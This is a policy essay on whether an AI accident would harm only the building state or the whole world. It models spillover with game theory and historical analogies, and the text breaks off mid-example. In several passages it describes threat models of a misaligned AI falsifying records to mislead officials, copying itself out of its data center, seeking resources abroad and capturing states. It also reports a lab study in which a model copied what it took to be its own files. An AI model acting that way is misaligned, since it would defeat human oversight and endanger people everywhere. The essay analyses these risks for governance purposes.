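# Whether an AI accident would harm only the state that builds the system or the whole world, and who should pay for restraint

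## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Companies in a few countries are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, think people could lose control of such a system. Most writing on the politics of this risk is about the race between the United States and China, and whether the two could agree to slow down. A narrower question underlying that debate is how much of the damage would fall on a state that lost control of a system, and how much on everyone else. The answer affects whether a state has reasons of its own to hold back, what kind of bargain rivals would need, and whether countries that don't build these systems should pay for other countries' caution.

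Two imagined accidents show the extremes. In one, a government hands much of its administration to an AI system, including tax collection, welfare payments and the balancing of the power grid. The system pursues goals its makers never intended and falsifies the records that officials use to check it. By the time anyone notices, the state cannot run without it. Salaries go unpaid, the courts stop, and the government may fall. Banks and ministries across the border keep working because the system never had access to them.

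In the other accident, the system copies itself out of the data center where its makers trained it, and after that it hardly matters which country built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could do this easily, much as computer viruses spread now. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

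### Accidents, builders and the spillover share

An AI accident is serious unintended harm from an AI system, especially one whose makers have lost control of it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a usable test for loss of control, which is whether the system acts largely on its own toward objectives that its operators cannot reliably predict, limit or override. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system could do great harm without malice, as a by-product of pursuing another goal, for instance by using up resources that people need.

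An accident differs from deliberate misuse because nobody chooses its victims, so who would be harmed is an open question. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen chooses the victims, as does a government that turns its AI on a rival. The literature often discusses accidents and misuse together. For example, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, treats misuse, uncontrolled AI and instability between great powers as a single harm.

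A frontier AI system is one of the most capable of its time, and a builder is a state in whose territory, or under whose authority, someone develops one. All other states are non-builders, whether by choice or for lack of means. Treating the state as the builder is a simplification, since private firms do most of the work and make most of the day-to-day decisions. Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification by assuming that countries guide what their firms do.

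Private harm is accident damage that falls only on the builder, while shared harm falls on builders and non-builders alike. Most real accidents would probably fall somewhere between, so it is useful to measure how much of the harm spreads. The spillover share, *s*, is the damage another state suffers divided by the damage the builder suffers. If an accident kills 1,000 people in the builder's territory and 200 in each of ten neighboring countries, *s* is 0.2 for each neighbor, although the ten together lose twice as many people as the builder. An *s* of 0 means private harm and an *s* of 1 means fully shared harm. It can exceed 1 if, for example, the builder has good defenses against its own system and its neighbors have none.

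Published models of the AI race mostly fix this number by assumption. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if either of two countries takes the fast and risky route, both suffer the same loss, so *s* is 1. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race between companies in which *s* is 0. In each round a company chooses a safe step, which costs money and advances it by 1 unit, or an unsafe step, which advances it by 1.5. Unsafe steps raise the chance of a setback at the end of the race that wipes out all of that company's earnings but none of its rival's. Neither paper tries to measure how far damage would really spread. Abraham and colleagues do mention, as a possible extension of their model, that one country might be better placed than another to "externalize risks" from uncontrolled AI.

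### Who decides, who gains, who suffers, who pays

Arguments about AI races tend not to separate four questions: who decides to build, who gains the prize, who suffers the harm, and who pays for restraint. The prize is the economic, military or political advantage of building first. Restraint means that a state does not build the system, or builds it more slowly than it could in order to make it safer.

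The people who decide to build a dam, benefit from it and are endangered by it can be different. An upstream country's government decides to build the dam, and that country's farmers get the water, but if it bursts, it floods villages on both sides of the border. These facts don't settle who should pay for a stronger wall. The upstream country might pay because it creates the danger, or the downstream country might pay because it has the most to lose.

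Suppose an upstream government can save $10 million by building a cheap dam instead of a sound one. Given the chance that the cheap dam bursts, the expected damage is $4 million upstream and $12 million downstream. The government weighs the $10 million saving against its own $4 million in damage and builds the cheap dam, though the two countries together can expect to lose $16 million to save $10 million. Economists call the $12 million an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others and that the party ignores. If all $16 million of damage fell upstream, the government would pay for the sound dam without being asked.

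The same calculation for AI has three terms. Let *p* be the extra chance of an accident from building fast, *D* the damage to the builder, and *s* the damage to one other state as a share of *D*. The builder weighs its own added expected damage, *pD*, against the prize. The other state bears a further expected damage of *psD*, which is the externality. If an accident would harm only the builder, *s* is 0 and there is no externality.

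### Two games

The dam has one decision-maker, but when two states can both build, the best choice for each may depend on what the other does. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player better than the alternatives whatever the others do. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone.

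*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains equilibrium with the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favorite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, because each one's best choice depends on where the other goes. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be fair or the best outcome available, and when there are several, knowing them is not enough to predict which will occur.

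The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each cell of the table lists suspect 1's payoff first and suspect 2's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Suspect 2 stays silent | Suspect 2 betrays |
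|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Suspect 1 betrays** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If suspect 2 stays silent, suspect 1 gets 4 by betraying and 3 by staying silent. If suspect 2 betrays, suspect 1 gets 1 by betraying and 0 by staying silent. Betrayal is therefore dominant for suspect 1, and by the same reasoning for suspect 2, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Changing the payoffs does help. With a fine of 2 for betrayal, silence is better whatever the other suspect does (3 against 2, and 0 against −1). Repetition can help too. Abraham and colleagues recall the standard result that patient players who meet repeatedly, with no known last round, can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If everyone knows which round is last, no one can retaliate after it, so both players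 betray in that round. The threat then has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together. Either can catch a hare alone, though they get in each other's way if both chase hares.

| Stag hunt | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
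| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a hunter's partner goes for the stag, the hunter does best by joining in, which yields 4 instead of 3. If the partner goes for hares, the hunter should also go for hares, which yields 2 instead of 0. So there are two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. But with these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the partner will do so is greater than two in three. No fine is necessary, but each hunter needs good reason to trust the other, which is why writers also call the stag hunt a coordination, assurance or trust game.

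The two games differ only in whether a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too. In an AI race, restraint corresponds to staying silent or hunting the stag, and racing corresponds to betraying or hunting the hare. A prisoner's dilemma between states would call for penalties or payments that change what racing is worth, whereas a stag hunt would call for inspection and other ways of showing each state that its rival has stopped. Writers disagree about which game states are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the common view that racing is the dominant strategy and rejects it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can. If an accident is likely enough and harmful enough to the state that causes it, restraint can be the dominant strategy, a case that neither table shows.

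### Who builds in December 2026

Firms in the United States build most of the world's frontier AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies, including the food-delivery company Meituan, make competitive models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability score, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That is a rough guide to China's position, since Chinese firms are a major force in open-weight AI. Business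 Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the American lead had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in score can still take months to make up, but Stanford also found that the lead had switched several times since early 2025, which Epoch AI's index does not show. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen, perhaps to nine months, as export controls on chips take effect. It is fair to say that China is some months behind. A few developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, train models further from the frontier, and most states train none at all.

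### The claim to test

If an AI accident would harm only the state that builds the system, a government that understands the danger will hold back in its own interest, without a treaty or a payment. If the accident would also harm other states, the builder leaves much of the harm out of its decision, and states have to negotiate restraint with one another.

Ordinary regulation gives the first half some support. The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *The Hopium Wars* that the United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for products such as drugs and aircraft out of national self-interest. But AI offers a prize that a drug does not. A state that values the prize highly enough, or thinks an accident unlikely, may race to build AI even if an accident would harm only that state.

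"Spreading" in the second half can mean two things. The damage may be divided among countries, as when a flood that would have drowned one valley runs off into three. The builder then suffers less than it otherwise would and has less reason to be careful. The damage may also be repeated, so that every country suffers in full what the builder suffers. The builder then has as much to fear from its own accident as before, but its own restraint no longer keeps it safe, because a rival's accident would harm it too.

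Researchers who assume that the worst AI accidents would harm every state reach opposite conclusions about whether states would race. Roussel and colleagues call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" that threatens the developer and its rival alike, and argue that once states consider this cost high enough, each has a selfish reason to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that every player bears the catastrophe equally, but in its model the cost cancels out of each player's decision, however large it is, and the players race.

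## How far an AI accident would spread

Whatever modelers assume, how far a real accident spread would depend partly on the system and partly on where people were using it.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "reach" as one of seven dimensions for describing AI risks. Reach is internalized if the harm falls mostly on the people or organizations involved in an activity, and external if it extends to others. The scheme doesn't transfer neatly to states. Chin gives chemical, biological and nuclear attacks an internalized reach, although a pathogen crosses borders easily. Accidents can be sorted by which states they would harm into three kinds: contained failures, captured states and cross-border systems.

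### Three kinds of accident

In a contained failure, an AI system damages only what its operators have connected it to, as when the imagined government loses its tax office and power grid to a faulty system. Other countries lose some trade and may take in refugees, but their ministries go on working, so *s* is probably below 0.1 for most of them. Neighbors that share infrastructure are more exposed. In September 2003, a tree touching a power line in Switzerland set off a failure that blacked out almost all of Italy, while most of Switzerland kept its power. Military systems are another exception, because a faulty weapons system may hit foreigners first. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI harm across borders, lists military systems that start or escalate a conflict on their own among the catastrophes that no single state could handle.

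An AI system captures a state when it gains lasting power there and officials can no longer overrule or replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making the important decisions. Either could lead to capture in one country while the rest of the world carried on, so the damage would stay within that country, at least for a while. Later effects would depend on what the system was trying to achieve and how powerful the state was. A system controlling a small, poor state could trouble its neighbors, but one controlling a nuclear power could use that country's weapons, spies and companies.

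A cross-border system has copies running in the builder's country and several others, and it can obtain money, computing power or human help in each. For a typical connected country, *s* might be near 1, but a country with few computers and little foreign trade might suffer much less.

| Kind of accident | Rough *s* for one other state | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Contained failure | 0 to 0.1 | A shared power grid or banking system; control of weapons |
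| Captured small state | 0.1 to 0.3 | Weak neighbors; a regional war |
| Captured great power | 0.3 to 1 | War; other states' dependence on its technology |
| Cross-border system | 0.5 to above 1 | Poor defenses; heavy use of connected services |

These figures are judgements, and a reader could reasonably halve or double most of them. Nobody has seen a captured state or a cross-border system of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Experts also disagree about whether the severe cases are possible. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, found that some consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

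An average of *s*, the other state's loss as a fraction of the builder's, should weight each accident by the builder's loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the builder loses 1 unit in the 90% of serious accidents that are contained failures, 10 in the 9% that are captured states, and 1,000 in the 1% that are cross-border systems. Let *s* be 0.05, 0.4 and 1 respectively. If every accident counts equally, the average is about 0.09, which makes AI accidents look like a domestic problem. But the builder's expected loss per accident is 0.9 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.8 units, and the other state's is 0.045 + 0.36 + 10, or about 10.4. The weighted average of *s* is therefore about 0.88.

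Most accidents could therefore harm only the state where they happen, even if most of the expected damage is international. This result depends heavily on the rarest case. If cross-border systems account for only one accident in 10,000, and contained failures make up the difference, *s* falls to about 0.26. People who agree about ordinary failures can disagree widely about how much of the danger is international if they disagree about how likely a global accident is.

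### The case for global harm

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, write that if a state loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority, "it jeopardizes the security of all states". Roussel and colleagues make the same claim through the "public cost" in their model, and they contrast uncontrolled superintelligence in this respect with traditional threats such as nuclear weapons.

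Neither paper spends long defending the claim, but the reasoning behind it is fairly easy to reconstruct. It has four premises:

1. Software is easy to copy.
2. Computer networks and supply chains cross borders.
3. A system that seeks resources has no reason to stop at a border.
4. No other state could stop it.

Copying removes the usual effect of distance. Radioactive fallout thins out as it travels, as it did after Chernobyl, but the thousandth copy of a program works as well as the first, whether it runs in Brazil or California.

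The copies can spread across borders through international networks. A company in one country may rent servers in another and serve customers in fifty. Tran argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains for this reason, and expects it to become more frequent and more severe as deployment spreads. Harm can also spread through shared technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, ten banks that use one model are more likely to make the same mistake on the same morning than ten banks that use different systems.

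The premise about resources rests on the observation that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. A system that would pursue its goal better with more of them has a reason to get them wherever they are. It may even prefer to get them abroad, where the police and regulators of the state that built it have no authority, and where a copy of it would survive if that state shut down every machine at home.

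The last premise is that the system would be too capable for anyone to contain. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AGI systems with goals at odds with human values might seek power to achieve those goals and, being by definition more powerful than people, could plausibly disempower humanity. If humanity as a whole could not resist, neither could a state that had no part in building the system.

### The case for containment

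Hardware is one reason to think an accident would stay within the country where it began, or spread only partway. Building a frontier system takes a vast number of specialized chips, housed in a limited number of large data centers. Roussel and colleagues themselves rely on this concentration when they reduce the race to two players. A system that needs such a site is easier to find than a computer virus, and its owners can cut the power. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states could disrupt an AI project fairly easily, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

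Other states would also have defenses, and perhaps some warning. A government that saw a rival losing control of a system could cut connections to that country, inspect its own networks and move essential services onto separate equipment. Bengio and colleagues list similar measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, including dividing networks into isolated parts, shutting down infected systems automatically and restoring data from offline backups. To keep *s* low, a state only has to protect its own territory.

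In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Agents failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress. They could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it took to be its own files to a new server, but Bengio and colleagues judged that this was still far from being able to survive outside the laboratory.

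Killing everyone would also be difficult. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by three RAND researchers, tests the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as the means. Michael Vermeer, one of the three, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

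They found that a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered, and the war would produce less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs. They considered a pandemic a more plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Some communities would also isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but they thought an AI could make the planet uninhabitable if it secretly arranged the mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases.

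Vermeer argues that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the physical systems needed to achieve it, could hide its actions and get people to help it, and could keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

### Testing the two cases

The RAND findings concern the size of the worst disaster more than how widely the damage would spread. The team deliberately excluded global catastrophes and the collapse of society because it was studying only human extinction. In its nuclear scenario, humanity survives, but hundreds of millions of people die on several continents, most of them in states that did not build the system. Measured by *s*, that harm is very close to fully shared.

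Vermeer's remark about accidents rules out extinction as a side effect of some other malfunction, but not a system that pursues extinction although nobody meant it to. Vermeer grants that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four abilities, which would be an accident under the definition used here.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, criticizes the RAND study on different grounds. Its paper *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that a system that had taken control could exterminate people by simple means and take its time, since it would probably stay in control. That is a fair reply to the claim that survivors would be hard to reach, but it assumes that the system already rules everywhere, and whether one state's accident could lead to that is the point in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful. They treat an initial failure, its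 spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance of recovery as separate steps, and insist that each needs its own argument.

The premise that an AI system could be copied outside the state that built it holds up well, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Training a frontier model from scratch may take one of the largest computing sites in the world, but companies already download open-weight models and run them on their own servers. Concentrated hardware therefore limits where a system can be built, and how many copies can run at once, more than it limits where a copy can go. A hidden copy on a few stolen servers would still have much less power than the same system with a whole data center, and it would have to buy, rent or steal more chips without attracting notice.

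The argument that AI agents cannot work alone for long is much weaker in December than it was in February. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The two reports use different measures, since finishing half of the tasks is a lower bar than finishing them reliably, and neither tests whether agents could survive outside a laboratory.

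An AI accident could spread through international networks, though states can close part of that route. Disconnecting is expensive for a country that depends on foreign cloud services, payments and software, and its government would have to recognize the danger first. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, and they can't say whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A country that already runs its essential services offline would be better protected, but it would give up much of the benefit of AI. Disconnecting from the builder's country would not stop a copy of the system that was already on domestic machines, or one that another government had agreed to host in return for a promised advantage.

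Sienicki and Sienicki stress that controlling resources might help a system reach some other goal, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. Many faulty systems would have no reason to spread to another country. An AI that falsified a tax office's records to meet its targets, for example, would gain nothing from entering a neighbouring country's tax office. The idea that a system would keep seeking resources fits one that plans far ahead and is able to get them, and such a system is also the most likely to do great harm.

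Much of the disagreement is about the remaining claim, that no state could stop it. *Against racing to AGI* gets this claim partly from a definition, because the paper is about systems more powerful than people. The claim is reasonable for such a system, and *s* would be close to 1 for every state within its reach. It is probably false for a less capable system, because other states would have their own experts, police and AI systems, and some would have time to prepare while the builder's territory was being hit first.

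Hendrycks and colleagues discuss sabotaging a project before it succeeds, when the target is a known building. After an escape there might be many targets, some of them in the saboteur's own country, so their point doesn't settle how far an accident would spread. The outcome also depends on whether the spread is visible. If a system damaged its home country for a month before moving on, other states might hold it off. If it placed copies abroad before doing anything alarming, no state would have advance warning.

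The case that an AI accident would harm the whole world is strongest for systems that don't yet exist, while the case that the harm would be contained fits present systems better. This offers little reassurance to states that aren't building AI, because the builders are trying to create those future systems.

### Open weights and imported AI

The accidents described so far start in the builder's territory and spread outward. But people in other countries may already have chosen to use the system, in which case an accident could reach them without anything having to escape.

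Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be. Criticality is the importance of what the system is connected to, such as a power grid or a bank. Access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, including the internet and cloud computing. Permissions are the actions people have authorized it to take, such as running code or moving money. All three depend on the people who deploy the model, who may be in another country. The same model might answer hotel booking questions in the country that built it and control water pumps in a country that imported it.

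American firms' use of Chinese models shows in detail how this happens. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They consider an AI model harder to deal with because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which keep the original's training and behavior without any disclosure of where it came from.

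IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report on the investigation, reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

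Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China, as the committees acknowledge. But it does not protect against a fault in the model itself, because the fault is downloaded with it. Such a fault might show up only in unusual circumstances. The committees found that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary testing may not detect. The same is true of models from other countries.

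The investigation is not evidence that an accident has spread in this way. Two Republican chairmen wrote it, and their main concerns are dependence on Beijing, stolen technology and security. Their account of breaches at South Korean banks describes misuse, in which an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a Chinese model. The companies' own accounts of what they run are more useful here than the chairmen's account of Beijing's intentions, because harm would spread by the same route whether or not anyone intended it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, makes this point about the spread of Chinese AI, which it thinks embeds security weaknesses in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS 2026).

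Open models have spread worldwide. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The count is of files and doesn't show how many businesses depend on them, and many of the files probably have few users. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* suggests that Chinese open models are overtaking American ones in how widely others use and adapt them, but warns that adoption is inherently hard to measure. The derivatives would not all fail together, because developers change a model when they adapt it, and some changes would remove a fault while others would make it worse.

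If people can reach a model only through its maker's servers, a fault in it could affect every foreign customer on the same day, but the maker, if still in control, can also correct or withdraw the model for all of them at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. Once a firm publishes the weights, its home state therefore loses much of its power to limit the harm from the firm's mistakes. Governments of other countries where the model is used can still act within their own territory. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to require a record of the AI components in a product.

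The United States can at least consider this because it has its own leading models and specialists to inspect foreign ones. Most importing countries have neither. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes the global supply chain for AI software as incredibly difficult to audit, whoever made the software. One reason is that models have tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that determine their behavior, and nobody can simply read off what they do. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, officials in their country may be able to test it, but they can't examine how the American firm trained the underlying model.

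Even governments with specialist institutes don't all look for the same risks. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An importing state that relied on foreign testing would inherit the testing country's priorities.

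### When other states suffer more than the builder

The simplest reason *s* can exceed 1 is that a system is used abroad. Suppose a firm exports a model for managing hospitals, but few hospitals in its own country use it. The model fails, and the importing country suffers $200 million in damage, while the builder's country loses $10 million in sales and repairs. Then *s* is 20. A high *s* can mean that the damage abroad was large or only that the builder's country lost little, so *s* is useful only alongside the damage itself. In either case, the builder has little reason of its own to prevent the failure.

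The builder may also be better defended than other states. Its engineers know how they trained the system and what went wrong in testing, and they have the logs and the original files. Its government can meet with them the same day, while a foreign government may learn of the accident from the news. If defense requires advanced AI, the builder has that too, along with the chips to run it. It would lose some of this advantage if its most capable systems were the ones that had failed.

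Weak institutions could increase the damage further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that a fragile state in a long conflict may be tempted to replace missing officials and officers with AI, which would give a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) more information and autonomy. People in such a state may also find it harder to notice a problem, find its cause and intervene. The paper describes this part of its analysis as speculative and notes that the effect could shrink or reverse if AI supported human officials instead of replacing them. The argument also depends on such states obtaining highly capable systems, perhaps through open weights.

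Other considerations lower *s*. A builder is likely to connect its own systems to more of its economy, and sooner, than a country that barely uses AI. Bengio and colleagues report adoption rates above 50% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and below 10% in many poorer countries. Most of those poorer countries would be less exposed to a faulty model than Singapore, a small state that makes heavy use of other countries' technology. That protection will weaken as they adopt AI, and it would do little to shield them from a captured great power that went to war.

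Because *s* compares amounts of damage, it can also hide how badly a small country has fared. If an accident costs the United States $50 billion and a small neighbor $10 billion, *s* for the neighbor is 0.2. The American loss is less than 0.2% of a year's output, but if the neighbor produces $20 billion a year, it has lost half a year's output.

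## When the builder bears the harm: is restraint then self-interested?

Nearly all the damage from a contained failure, and perhaps from the capture of a small state, would fall on the builder. Self-interest is most likely to produce restraint in these cases, but it can still fail, depending on who decides inside the state and what the state expects its rivals to do.

### A danger that deters its own user

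Let *b* be what a state expects to gain by building, and let *k* be its expected accident damage, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm at home. A purely self-interested state builds if *b* is greater than *k*.

Suppose a system is worth $300 billion to its builder, and an accident would cost the builder $5 trillion. If the chance of an accident is 10%, *k* is $500 billion and the state does better not to build. If the chance is 4%, *k* is $200 billion and the state builds, for an average gain of $100 billion. Even if the accident happens, the bet was sound and nobody else bears the harm. As long as the harm falls only on the builder and the state judges the odds correctly, building does not leave the world worse off on average. If the same accident also did $5 trillion of damage abroad, the state would still build at 4%, although the world as a whole could expect to lose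 $100 billion.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made this argument in an online exchange about unsafe technologies. If the risk of dying in a plane crash far outweighs the value of flying, people don't fly. If it doesn't, they fly and are better off on average, although some die. Garfinkel concluded that an unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents fall mainly on people who don't use it. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can harm many people who had no part in the research, while a bridge that might collapse mostly endangers the people who cross it.

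Garfinkel also expected such dangers to shrink with time, unless an early accident left nobody alive to fix the technology. The more dangerous a technology is, the less anyone wants to use it, and everyone has some reason to solve what is largely an engineering problem. For these reasons, Garfinkel worried more about technologies that harm outsiders when they work as intended.

Another participant replied that competition can outweigh self-protection. A state that cares about its position relative to a rival may accept a danger it would otherwise refuse, and the usual arguments for AI risk depend on this. Garfinkel agreed that this could happen, but only under demanding conditions. The technology must bring its user a large benefit at little personal risk, create a large risk for others, and become safer only slowly.

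Weapons of mass destruction fit these conditions unusually well. They can deter an invasion, so states accept a lot of danger to have them. They exist to kill many people, so a mistake can kill many too. Much of the danger comes from people wrongly deciding to use them, which engineers can't easily fix. Keeping the weapons ready for use makes a wrong decision more likely. Garfinkel found it easiest to see how AI accidents could make the world permanently worse if AI resembled such weapons, and much harder if the harm came gradually from many ordinary systems. In a later talk, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel (2023) named dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals as the key threats, and urged people to concentrate on situations in which careful action could still lead to safe AI.

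The participant who replied also doubted that safety is mostly engineering, because checklists, maintenance and organizational culture matter too. That seems right for AI, since a laboratory in a hurry can skip a test it knows how to run.

### Bombers over Greenland

The example in the reply was the American practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air during the Cold War. Commanders wanted some bombers to survive a surprise attack, and planners weighed the chance of a crash against that advantage.

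On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard one of these bombers over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the crew bailed out and the plane crashed on sea ice about seven and a half miles from the American air base at Thule. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. One of the seven crew members died. The cleanup lasted until September and cost $9.4 million. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland* (2026), a Military.com article, reports that more than 700 American and Danish specialists and about 1,200 Danish and local workers worked on the cleanup, and cites an official estimate that they removed 90% of the plutonium.

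The United States had a great deal to gain from these flights, because the bomber was secretly watching the radar at Thule that was meant to warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the bomber crashed, the United States would lose a plane and perhaps its crew, while the people who lived and hunted around the bay would be left with the plutonium.

The record is less clear-cut than the reply's account, in which Denmark had declared itself free of nuclear weapons and the United States had simply ignored it. Within hours of the crash, the Danish foreign minister and prime minister both said there could be no nuclear flights over Greenland. But documents in the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* show that an earlier Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American nuclear deployments there, even though Danish officials worried about accidents. In 1961, the US Air Force told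 the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it knew of no restrictions on nuclear flights over Greenland, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. So a Danish leader had accepted a risk on behalf of people who did not know about it.

After the crash, the United States stopped its airborne nuclear alert flights immediately, and by April it had moved the flights that monitored the radar to Alaska (Sri Lanka Guardian, 2025). This made any later crash more likely to happen on American soil. Foreign pressure probably contributed to these changes. Ten days after the accident, a State Department intelligence memo, *Implications of the B-52 Crash for US-Scandinavian Military Arrangements* (Hughes, 1968), warned that Denmark, Iceland and possibly Norway might demand formal assurances that no nuclear-armed planes would fly over them. Four months of negotiation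 produced a new agreement with Denmark. The flights were also easier to give up because land-based missiles and submarines could increasingly do the same job at less risk.

### A race in which only the reckless get hurt

The Greenland flights combined pressure to keep up with a rival and a risk that fell on others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which accidents hurt only the competitor that causes them, which helps show what competition does without the risk to others.

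The rules are an earlier version of those in *Humans Are More Diverse*, where cutting corners is faster and cheaper but risks a setback in which the company loses all its earnings, while its rival loses nothing. In this version, two companies race to complete a fixed number of development steps. Safety costs 1 per step, and in the main example an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast. They share a market income of 4 per step in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. At each step, customers may discover an unsafe company's shortcuts, and the company then loses that step's income. A company's probability of a setback is proportional to how often it cut corners.

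If the race is only 100 steps long, the prize is worth 100 per step and the market income hardly matters. Two safe companies tie and get 50 per step each. An unsafe company racing against a safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per step, and two unsafe companies get 75 each. The chance of a setback reduces both unsafe figures. If it is 60%, the average payoffs, leaving out the small market income, are these:

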